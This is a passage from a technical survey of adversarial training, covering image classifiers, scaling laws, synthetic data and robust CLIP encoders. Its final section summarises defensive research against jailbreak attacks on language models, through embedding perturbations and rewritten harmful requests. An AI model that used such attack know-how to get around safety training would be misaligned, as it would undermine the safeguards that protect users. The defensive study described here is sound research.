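| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On ImageNet-100, SORA's advantage is mainly in clean accuracy, which is almost eight points above N-FGSM's. Its robust accuracy is only 1.4 points above AAER's. The gap on PathMNIST is far larger, and Teymourian and colleagues could not close it by tuning the other methods without losing accuracy elsewhere.

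Their explanation emphasises varied perturbation sizes, but the adaptive calculation mattered more in the experiments. On PathMNIST, removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive calculation lowered it to 17.23%.

### Against multi-step training

Papers use different networks and schedules, which makes small gaps between their results hard to interpret. Pan and Yao retrained more than twenty methods for 100 epochs each, with 18-layer networks and no added images. They found that single-step training could match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on the PGD baseline. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training had 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% when evaluated with a running average of the weights. The second baseline is the fair comparison because the single-step methods also used weight averaging.

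The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at ε = 8/255 and training time on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet has smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet. LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training. The last row shows a method from Pan's paper on weight drift.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
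| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 33 |
| Fast | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |

N-FGSM takes just over a quarter as long as PGD training and is between one and three points less robust. LIET's robustness is within half a point of PGD training's on all three datasets, but it is somewhat less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, it classified 50.47% of them correctly, compared with 57.62% for PGD training.

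Pan's method adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. It also checks accuracy under PGD-10 after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if that accuracy drops more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, but four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

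This single-step method beat PGD training by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The reset never took effect on either dataset, so the gain must come from other parts of the training, most likely the penalties, whose strength Pan tuned separately for each dataset. The PGD baseline had no such penalties, and a fair comparison of single-step and multi-step attacks would use the same loss function for both. The result therefore shows that a well-designed single-step method can beat plain PGD training at 8/255, but not that a single-step attack is better for training than a multi-step one.

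At larger perturbation limits, PGD training still gives clearly higher accuracy under attack than single-step training. In experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues with an 18-layer network, the best single-step results were 20.59% at 16/255 and 12.03% at 26/255, compared with 24.77% and 14.42% for PGD-10.

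## From 2020: overfitting, synthetic data and scaling

Multi-step training rarely collapses as single-step training can, but it gradually overfits. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test images. Accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate first dropped at epoch 100. It then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

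Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. It surprised them because ordinary networks can usually train until they fit every training image without getting worse on new ones. They saw it on every dataset they tried. The final figure in the table is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
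| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

(The final ImageNet figure varied by almost nine points between epochs, so it is only a rough estimate.)

Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the curves smoother, but they still declined, and from a lower peak. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at the peak and at the end, but at every width the final accuracy was much lower than the peak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same peak and decline for a ResNet-18.

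### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights from the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. TRADES already depended on this. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end of training, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4%. They then applied early stopping to plain PGD training on a WideResNet-28-10 and measured 57.7% under PGD-20, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES.

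Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images slightly overstates that accuracy. Rice and colleagues therefore held back 1,000 training images and used them to choose the checkpoint. On a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint chosen on the test images.

Their early-stopped network matches TRADES under AutoAttack, with 53.42% accuracy, but it is twice as wide. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives a closer comparison because it uses a WideResNet-34-10 and no added images for every method. PGD training reached 52.60% at its best checkpoint, TRADES 53.08% and MART 51.10%. The original PGD-trained network, of the same type, has 44.04%. Better training settings, including early stopping, therefore added more than eight points to accuracy, while the choice between these three losses changed it by about two.

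### Flatter in the weights, flatter in the input

Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. They penalised large weights, blanked out a patch of each image (cutout) and blended pairs of images (mixup). Final accuracy was between 44.8% and 51.2%, below the 53.1% reached with early stopping. Only extra unlabelled images raised peak accuracy substantially, to 59.8%.

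Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, was more successful. It is based on the loss as a function of the weights instead of the input. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* found that this second surface was flat around the weights until the peak in robust accuracy and became sharper as the network overfitted. AWP trains the network to keep a low loss even when its weights are slightly wrong:

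min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), where ρ is the average loss on attacked images

Each layer of v can be at most a fraction γ, typically 0.5%, of the size of the same layer of w.

1. Attack the batch with PGD-10.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and move the weights one step in the direction that raises their loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at these shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and apply that gradient.

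This takes about 8% longer than ordinary PGD training. On a ResNet-18, it raised the best accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39%. In a run with γ = 1%, it raised final accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%, removing most of the decline. Random changes to the weights did not work, because changes large enough to have any effect disrupted training.

AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES, but only from 59.53% to 60.05% for a network trained with 500,000 extra images. The second gain may be smaller because AWP and extra data both reduce overfitting. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributed AWP's gain mainly to reduced overfitting. It also found that large weight perturbations lowered the best robust accuracy, probably because resisting them uses up the network's capacity.

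Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, argued that robust overfitting comes from lowering the loss on clean images, which adversarial training does implicitly. Subtracting the clean loss from the training objective and penalising input gradients each reduced the overfitting.

They also found that the training attack grows weaker as the loss surface becomes more curved. Suppose that changing two inputs by a and b, each between −1 and 1, changes the loss by

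a + b − 3ab

At the original image, the loss slopes upwards in both inputs, so FGSM raises both, but the loss falls by 1. Raising one input and lowering the other would have increased the loss by 3. An attack cannot exploit both the slope and the curvature here, and training against a badly chosen attack does little to flatten either. To address this, Li and Spratling add a weighted penalty on the difference between the logits for the clean and attacked images. They reported higher robustness than earlier smoothing methods, with less computation.

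In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link part of the gap between training and test accuracy to image backgrounds. Removing the background lowered accuracy for some ImageNet classes and raised it for others, so their method estimates for each image whether the background helps. They report a smaller gap on CIFAR and ImageNet.

### Why robustness may need more data

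Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small. Their adversarially trained network fitted the training set even under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. To find out whether a shortage of data could cause this, they analysed a much simpler problem with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each example has d inputs:

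x = yθ + noise

The vector θ has length √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every input. If σ is no more than a small constant times the fourth root of d, a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The classifier multiplies that example by its label to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of w·x for each new input. To reach 99% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to

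ε²√d

When a linear model is trained on one example, its weights w are mostly noise. In a clean test, the noise in different inputs largely cancels out. An attacker can prevent this by shifting the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is large when the weights are noisy. Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n. The attack stops working when εσ/√n is small enough, so n has to grow with ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d when σ is as large as the theorem allows.

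Take d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25, with every entry of θ equal to 1 or −1.

| | One example | Average of five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score for the correct class | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3,650 | 1,720 |
| Largest shift an attacker can cause | 12,100 | 5,700 |
| Clean error | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| Error under attack | 72% | 0.6% |

Training on one example gives a classifier that is excellent on clean inputs but fails on most attacked ones. Five examples are enough for both clean and robust accuracy here, and a problem with a hundred times as many input dimensions would need roughly ten times as many examples.

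Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error of any method is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. A better loss function or a different architecture therefore cannot make up for too few examples in this problem.

The theorem assumes data drawn from two Gaussian distributions, so it can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need. The gap also depends on the type of data. In a second model, where every input is either 1 or −1, linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first applied a threshold to each input needed no more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. This fits the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had learned to threshold the nearly black-and-white pixels of its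 input images.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Labels mattered less than images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, and ran adversarial training on both sets. This beat the previous best robust accuracy by more than five points. On a dataset of house numbers, adding extra images without their labels improved accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within one point of the gain with labels.

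They proved that this also works in the Gaussian problem. A few labelled examples are enough to train a classifier with good clean accuracy. Its predictions then serve as labels for many more examples, and averaging those examples removes the noise. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached the same conclusion. Its method achieved more than 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would have given.

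*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* then used larger networks. Its WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% accuracy under attack when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with extra real images. Its training recipe also raised accuracy with extra images from 59.53% to 62.76% on the smaller WideResNet-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues had used.

Generated images then replaced real ones. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reached 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images from generative models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, 8.96 points above the best earlier result without external data. This gain is surprising because the classifier could already use every image the generative models were trained on. Even random images drawn from a Gaussian distribution helped.

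*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for generated images to improve robustness. The classifier that labels the images must be accurate enough, few of the images can be adversarial examples for that classifier, and images like the real ones must be generated often enough. None of these conditions requires every image to look realistic. Generated images may help because each one adds a point around which the network must keep its prediction stable, and the 50,000 original images leave most such points untested.

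*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in small steps. It reached 70.69%, 4.6 points more than Gowal and colleagues, with half as many synthetic images and the same network, batch size and number of epochs. Image quality evidently matters as well as quantity.

### Where 30 points came from

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71%, the highest accuracy on RobustBench under the strongest known attack on each model. The table lists models from the first PGD-trained network to theirs. Each gain is measured from the row above, except the 2021 model's, which is measured from the network with no added images.

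| Model | WideResNet | Added images | Robust accuracy | Gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2017) | 34-10 | none | 44.04% | | |
| TRADES with AWP (2020) | 34-10 | none | 56.17% | 12.1 | training recipe |
| Large-network recipe (2020) | 70-16 | none | 57.14% | 1.0 | network size |
| Same recipe, extra data (2020) | 70-16 | real | 65.87% | 8.7 | real images |
| Generated data (2021) | 70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10% | 9.0 | synthetic images |
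| Better diffusion model (2023) | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% | 4.6 | image quality |
| Scaling-law model (2024) | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% | 3.0 | more and better images, larger network |

On the synthetic route, data account for up to 16.6 of the 29.7 points, the training recipe for 12.1 and network size for one. The figure for network size is misleading, because larger networks help more when there are more images. Moving from a WideResNet-28-10 to a 70-16 raised accuracy by about 3 points in several pairs of entries with added images. LAS-AT, a 2022 method, gained only 1.4 points from a WideResNet-34-10 to a 70-16 without them. No entry without added real or synthetic images exceeds 58.09%.

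A vision transformer has since passed 73.71%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in their detailed results table) and 95.76% clean accuracy. This appears to be the highest published result up to December 2026, although RobustBench does not list it. MeanSparse scored higher under AutoAttack, but not under the adapted attack described earlier.

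Vision transformers compare every patch of an image with every other patch, and they had previously done badly on small datasets because they overfit. Wu and colleagues trained theirs with TRADES on the 50 million synthetic images from the 2023 work. In a test with a smaller transformer, accuracy under PGD-40 rose from 56.85% with CIFAR-10 images alone to 71.29% with an even mix of real and synthetic images, and to 73.77% with 90% synthetic images. They kept the final weights instead of using early stopping.

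Longer training also helped their largest network, which had 302 million parameters. Its accuracy under attack was 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. It had fewer parameters than the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and was trained on a sixth as many unique synthetic images, of slightly lower quality, so the architecture probably contributed to the result.

Much of the newer work on training methods uses far smaller networks and does not match these figures. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module that rescales a ResNet-18's internal values. Accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack, a stronger test, it rose only from 44.28% to 47.28%, less than a third of the PGD-20 gain.

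### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much larger networks and more data could improve robust accuracy. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on seven sets of synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The sets differed in quality, mostly because they varied the number of steps the generator took. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The sets' FID scores ranged from 35.54 to 1.65.

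Training runs used 5 million to 100 million images from the four datasets that were large enough, and up to 30 million from the other three. Each network trained on almost every image only once. All runs used TRADES with ten attack steps, which made each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The runs covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

The researchers then fitted a formula for the test loss, which combines the loss on clean images with the TRADES penalty under PGD-40:

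L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is what remains when both are unlimited. Image quality enters through the other two constants:

B′ = B(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E(1 + FID)^η

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16. Poorer images therefore raise the floor E′ and leave less for additional data to improve. A straight line converts loss to accuracy under PGD-40, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack:

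accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

Putting numbers into the formula gives the following predictions.

| Parameters | Training images | FID | Loss | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 0.73 | 71.0% |
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.70 | 73.7% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.65 | 0.56 | 83.7% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 0.48 | 89.8% |

The last row is the predicted plateau near 90%, which requires perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. With images from the best generator in the study, the plateau would be about 84%.

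The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size (N) and amount of data (D). One training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, and the lowest loss comes from increasing N and D at nearly the same rate. By this formula, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it had used. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the earlier network's 70.69%.

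Their most robust model has 366 million parameters. They trained it on 500 million synthetic samples, drawn from 300 million unique images, and mixed in one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

### How far the curve can be trusted

The formula works well within the range of the experiments. It predicted the loss on two image sets held out from the fit, and it led to smaller and more accurate networks. The plateau lies far outside that range. The formula with quality terms did not fit the lowest-quality images well, and the quality exponents come from only three sets, none with an FID below 1.8.

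The predictions also depend on the form of the equation. Bartoldson and colleagues tried two others, one of which has no constant term to set a floor on the loss and so cannot produce a plateau. For images with an FID of 1.76 and 10²⁵ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.50 (about 88% accuracy), while the two formulas with a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63 (about 80% and 79%). The loss of 0.50 is below the main formula's floor for those images, which is 0.56. The data are not enough to establish whether there is a plateau or where it lies. Even for perfect images, the second formula with a floor puts it at about 87% instead of 90%.

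Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance on attacked images would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics chips available at the time. Their best model took a little over 10²¹. The estimate is very sensitive to the target accuracy because the curve of accuracy against computation is nearly flat there. With the published constants, the curve gives 88.7% accuracy at 10³⁰ operations and never reaches the 90.46% they measured for people. A target of 87% would take about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 3,800 times fewer. The figure itself is therefore less reliable than the broader conclusion that, beyond a certain point, extra computation improves this training method's results very little.

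All of this applies to WideResNets trained with TRADES. Wu and colleagues' results with a transformer suggest that a different architecture can shift the curve, and a more efficient training method might do the same.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the object they were labelled with. Researchers had chosen ε = 8/255 assuming that this does not happen. To test this assumption, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack, first in their attacked versions and then in their clean ones. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

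On average, the three people identified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 identified 44%. Assuming the people would have got all of the other 7,371 images right, the human average for the whole test set is 90.46%. The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This made 727 images invalid (7.3% of the test set). The commonly quoted figure of about 10% is the average human error, which also includes valid images that some of the people got wrong.

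In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example seeing a dog where the label was "horse". The other invalid images showed no clear object. Attacks on a robust network seem to produce such images because they have to change features that people also use. The weaker attacks used in training can also produce them, so some training images may have the wrong label.

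The study is small, and all three raters were members of the research team. They were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so their clean accuracy was between 85% and 89%. Some of their errors therefore came from tiny or unusual photographs rather than the attack. In other ways the study favours the raters, because it assumes without checking that they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, and it uses an attack designed to fool the network rather than people.

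A network could in principle exceed human accuracy, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct even where people see something else. The match between the human average and the predicted plateau is also weaker than it looks, since the plateau shifts by three points depending on the formula chosen.

Invalid images explain only part of the shortfall. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed all 727, their model's accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, while estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%. The other 1,902 images the model misclassified, 72% of its errors, counted as recognisable.

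## Larger images, pretrained encoders and perturbations outside the training limit

Most experiments on adversarial training use CIFAR-10 and a single kind of perturbation. Robust accuracy is lower on datasets with more classes, and often much lower under perturbations that training did not include.

### CIFAR-100

The leading CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 75.22% clean accuracy. It is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images. The same method, network and number of synthetic images give 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

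About half of this 28-point gap arises because the network is less accurate on CIFAR-100 even before the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack leaves 76% of the correctly classified images correct. If the same were true on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy would be 57%. The other 14 points arise because correct predictions on CIFAR-100 are easier to overturn. An attacker can aim for any of 99 wrong classes, many of them similar to the right one, such as oak and maple trees. Each class also has a tenth as many real training images as in CIFAR-10.

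Added images help here too. The best entry without them has 32.52%. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which is not on the leaderboard, does better than any entry. They trained it on the same number of synthetic images for 6,000 epochs and reported 44.07% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.45% clean accuracy.

MixedNUTS, third on the leaderboard, combines the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate, less robust one. Its clean accuracy is 83.08%, almost eight points above the leader's, and its robust accuracy is 41.80%, less than one point below the leader's. Adding a second network can therefore recover much of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training, but it requires running both networks.

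### Training recipes for ImageNet

On ImageNet the standard perturbation limit is 4/255, and the strongest models are no longer WideResNets. They include ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers. Croce and colleagues list these stronger models among those available for download from RobustBench.

| Model | Clean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
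| PGD training, Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse on the same Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| PGD training, ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| PGD training, ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| Gradient penalty, Swin-L | 79.36% | 53.82% |
| PGD training, ResNet-50 (2020) | 64.02% | 34.96% |

The top two models differ by six of the 5,000 test images, and Croce and colleagues warn that ImageNet figures vary slightly with software versions. MIMIR first trains the network to reconstruct clean images from attacked and partly hidden ones, then applies adversarial training. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) reports a slightly higher 60.04% for the second model in the table after a change to its activations. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone, which overestimates the robustness of MeanSparse, another method that modifies a finished network.

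Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained the second and fourth models for *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. They used three-step PGD for 300 epochs and heavy augmentation, meaning strong random changes to the training images such as altered colours, blended pairs and erased patches.

Earlier researchers had found that heavy augmentation could make adversarial training on ImageNet collapse. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, avoided this by starting from a network that already classified clean images well. This network has no robustness, but its low clean loss makes the first stage of adversarial training much easier. They also replaced the first layer of the standard ConvNeXt, which cuts the image into separate 4-by-4 patches, with a convolutional stem that shrinks the image gradually using two small overlapping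 filters.

They measured the effect of each change on a small ConvNeXt with 28.6 million parameters, using two attack steps in training.

| Training, each row adding to the last | Clean | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, random initial weights, light augmentation | 64.0% | 37.1% |
| Convolutional stem | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Start from a clean-trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Heavy augmentation | 69.1% | 47.5% |
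| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |

Together these changes added more than 12 points, while a third attack step added only 0.7. As on CIFAR-10, once the training attack was good enough, strengthening it helped less than changing the rest of the training recipe.

Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B on 224-pixel images, and testing it on 256-pixel images raised its robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. This is surprising because a larger image gives an attacker more colour values to change, each by up to the same ε. The extra detail evidently helped the network by more than enough to offset this.

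### Why 4/255 and 8/255 are hard to compare

The robust Swin-L keeps 75% of its clean accuracy under attack, almost the same share as the CIFAR-10 network, but the attack on it can change each colour value by only half as much.

| Dataset and network | ε | Clean | Robust | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 57% |
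| ImageNet, Swin-L | 4/255 | 78.92% | 59.56% | 75% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 8/255 | 71.7% | 33.2% | 46% |

For the last row, Singh and colleagues took their ConvNeXt-B trained at 4/255 and trained it for another 25 epochs at 8/255. Without the extra training, the network's accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 30.4%. So the ImageNet figures would be much lower if researchers used the CIFAR limit of 8/255.

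The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests would not be equivalent even at the same ε. A perturbation that changes all of an ImageNet image's 150,528 values by 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of 6.1, compared with 1.7 for a full CIFAR-10 perturbation at 8/255. By that measure, the ImageNet attacker can change the image more, despite the smaller ε. But a larger photograph also provides more evidence for classification, since an object covers many more pixels. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes. Robust accuracies are therefore best compared on the same dataset at the same ε.

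### Training on a billion web images

The highest published robust accuracy at 4/255 is well above the figures on the RobustBench list. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% clean accuracy with a method called AdvXL. They trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.3 billion captioned web images.

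To make this affordable, they spent most of the training on small images and weak attacks.

1. Shrink the images to 84 pixels a side and train on 5.12 billion samples, attacking each with only one or two PGD steps.
2. Fine-tune on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels with PGD-3.
3. Finish with 6.4 million samples at 336 pixels.

Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL uses a text encoder from CLIP and keeps it fixed. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors. Its training moves each image's vector closer to its own caption's vector and away from those of the other captions in the batch. AdvXL's attack changes an image to weaken the match with its caption, and training restores the match.

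In a test on ImageNet with a smaller transformer, low-resolution one-step training alone gave 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20. The short second stage, twenty epochs of fine-tuning, raised this to 52.5%. Training at full size throughout scored two points higher but needed four times as much computation in the first stage.

The scaling results are consistent with those on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet alone, the transformer ViT-H was only 0.2 points more robust than the smaller ViT-L, but with the larger ImageNet-21K it was 2.2 points more robust. For ViT-L, replacing ImageNet with the same number of samples from ImageNet-21K raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.7% to 56.1%. Using three times as many pre-training samples raised it to 58.3%, and using 400 million web images with a longer schedule raised it to 62.2%. Accuracy did not level off in these runs. The whole process took about 12 times as much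 computation as the robust Swin-L, for a gain of 11.4 points.

### Robust versions of CLIP

CLIP can classify images into categories it was never explicitly trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector best matches the image vector. A tiny perturbation of the image causes misclassification as easily in CLIP as in an ordinary classifier.

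In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image encoder with a method called TeCoA. It treats the match between the image and each class phrase as a logit, attacks the cross-entropy loss with PGD and trains on the perturbed images. This is ordinary adversarial training with text vectors as the final layer. It needs labels, and it pulls the encoder towards the classes of the fine-tuning set, usually ImageNet.

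Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, removed the labels. Their method, FARE, minimises

max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ is the original, which stays fixed. The attack pushes the image's vector as far as it can from the original one, and training pulls it back. With δ = 0, the same loss keeps the vectors of clean images close to where they were.

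Geometry explains why this protects any set of classes. Let t(a) and t(b) be the text vectors of two classes. If an attack leaves the image vector at a distance d from the original, it can change the difference between their scores by at most

d ‖t(a) − t(b)‖

Suppose the text vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they are 0.63 apart. If the right class originally leads by 0.06, the attack cannot reverse the order unless d exceeds about 0.095. The calculation works for any phrases, including ones chosen after training.

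Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP on ImageNet with each method. They measured robustness on 1,000 images per dataset using the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack. The zero-shot columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
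| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 74.2% | 46.1% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 75.2% | 60.6% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 70.4% | 52.4% |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it used. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is seven points higher at either training limit, and its robustness is similar or better. At an attack limit of 4/255, the two encoders trained at that limit have zero-shot accuracies of 31.9% and 32.4%.

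FARE preserves the original vectors, so it can replace the CLIP encoder in a model that answers questions about images, and the language part does not have to be retrained. TeCoA is less suited to this because it moves the vectors to fit the ImageNet classes.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains the image and text encoders adversarially from scratch on web data and reports much higher zero-shot robustness than light fine-tuning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) defends the text encoder, which earlier work had left undefended. It trains on captions with small character changes, so the attacked captions are still real text.

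### Language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Tokens are discrete, so a PGD step cannot alter one slightly. Searching over token changes is possible but slow, and adversarial training would have to repeat that search for every example.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the vectors instead:

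min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, e(x) + δ, y) ]

Here e(x) is the sequence of token vectors for a harmful request, δ is a small change to each vector, and y is a safe reply. The inner search looks for changes that make the safe reply less likely and the harmful one more likely. Training then adjusts the model to make the safe reply more likely and the harmful one less likely under those changes, while a further term on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful.

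They applied two versions of the method to five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters, then measured how often established attacks that change the text led to harmful answers. Both versions greatly reduced the attacks' success rate, so robustness to small changes in the vectors carried over, at least partly, to changes in the text.

However, the two kinds of change overlap very little. If the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 and the limit is 0.1, every real substitution lies outside the limit, and the search produces only training examples that no user could enter. An attacker can also add words or rewrite the request, which a limit of ε on each vector doesn't describe. Training on continuous perturbations may still help by making the loss less steep, which weakens attacks that use the gradient to choose tokens. But a small gradient near one token is only weak evidence of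 what the loss will be at another.

*MixAT* (2025), by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, combines rewritten requests with perturbations of their embeddings. At least one of several attacks succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests with this method, compared with more than 50% with earlier defences. Both language and image models can look robust to each attack separately and still fail often when the attacker can choose between them.

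### A larger limit or another norm

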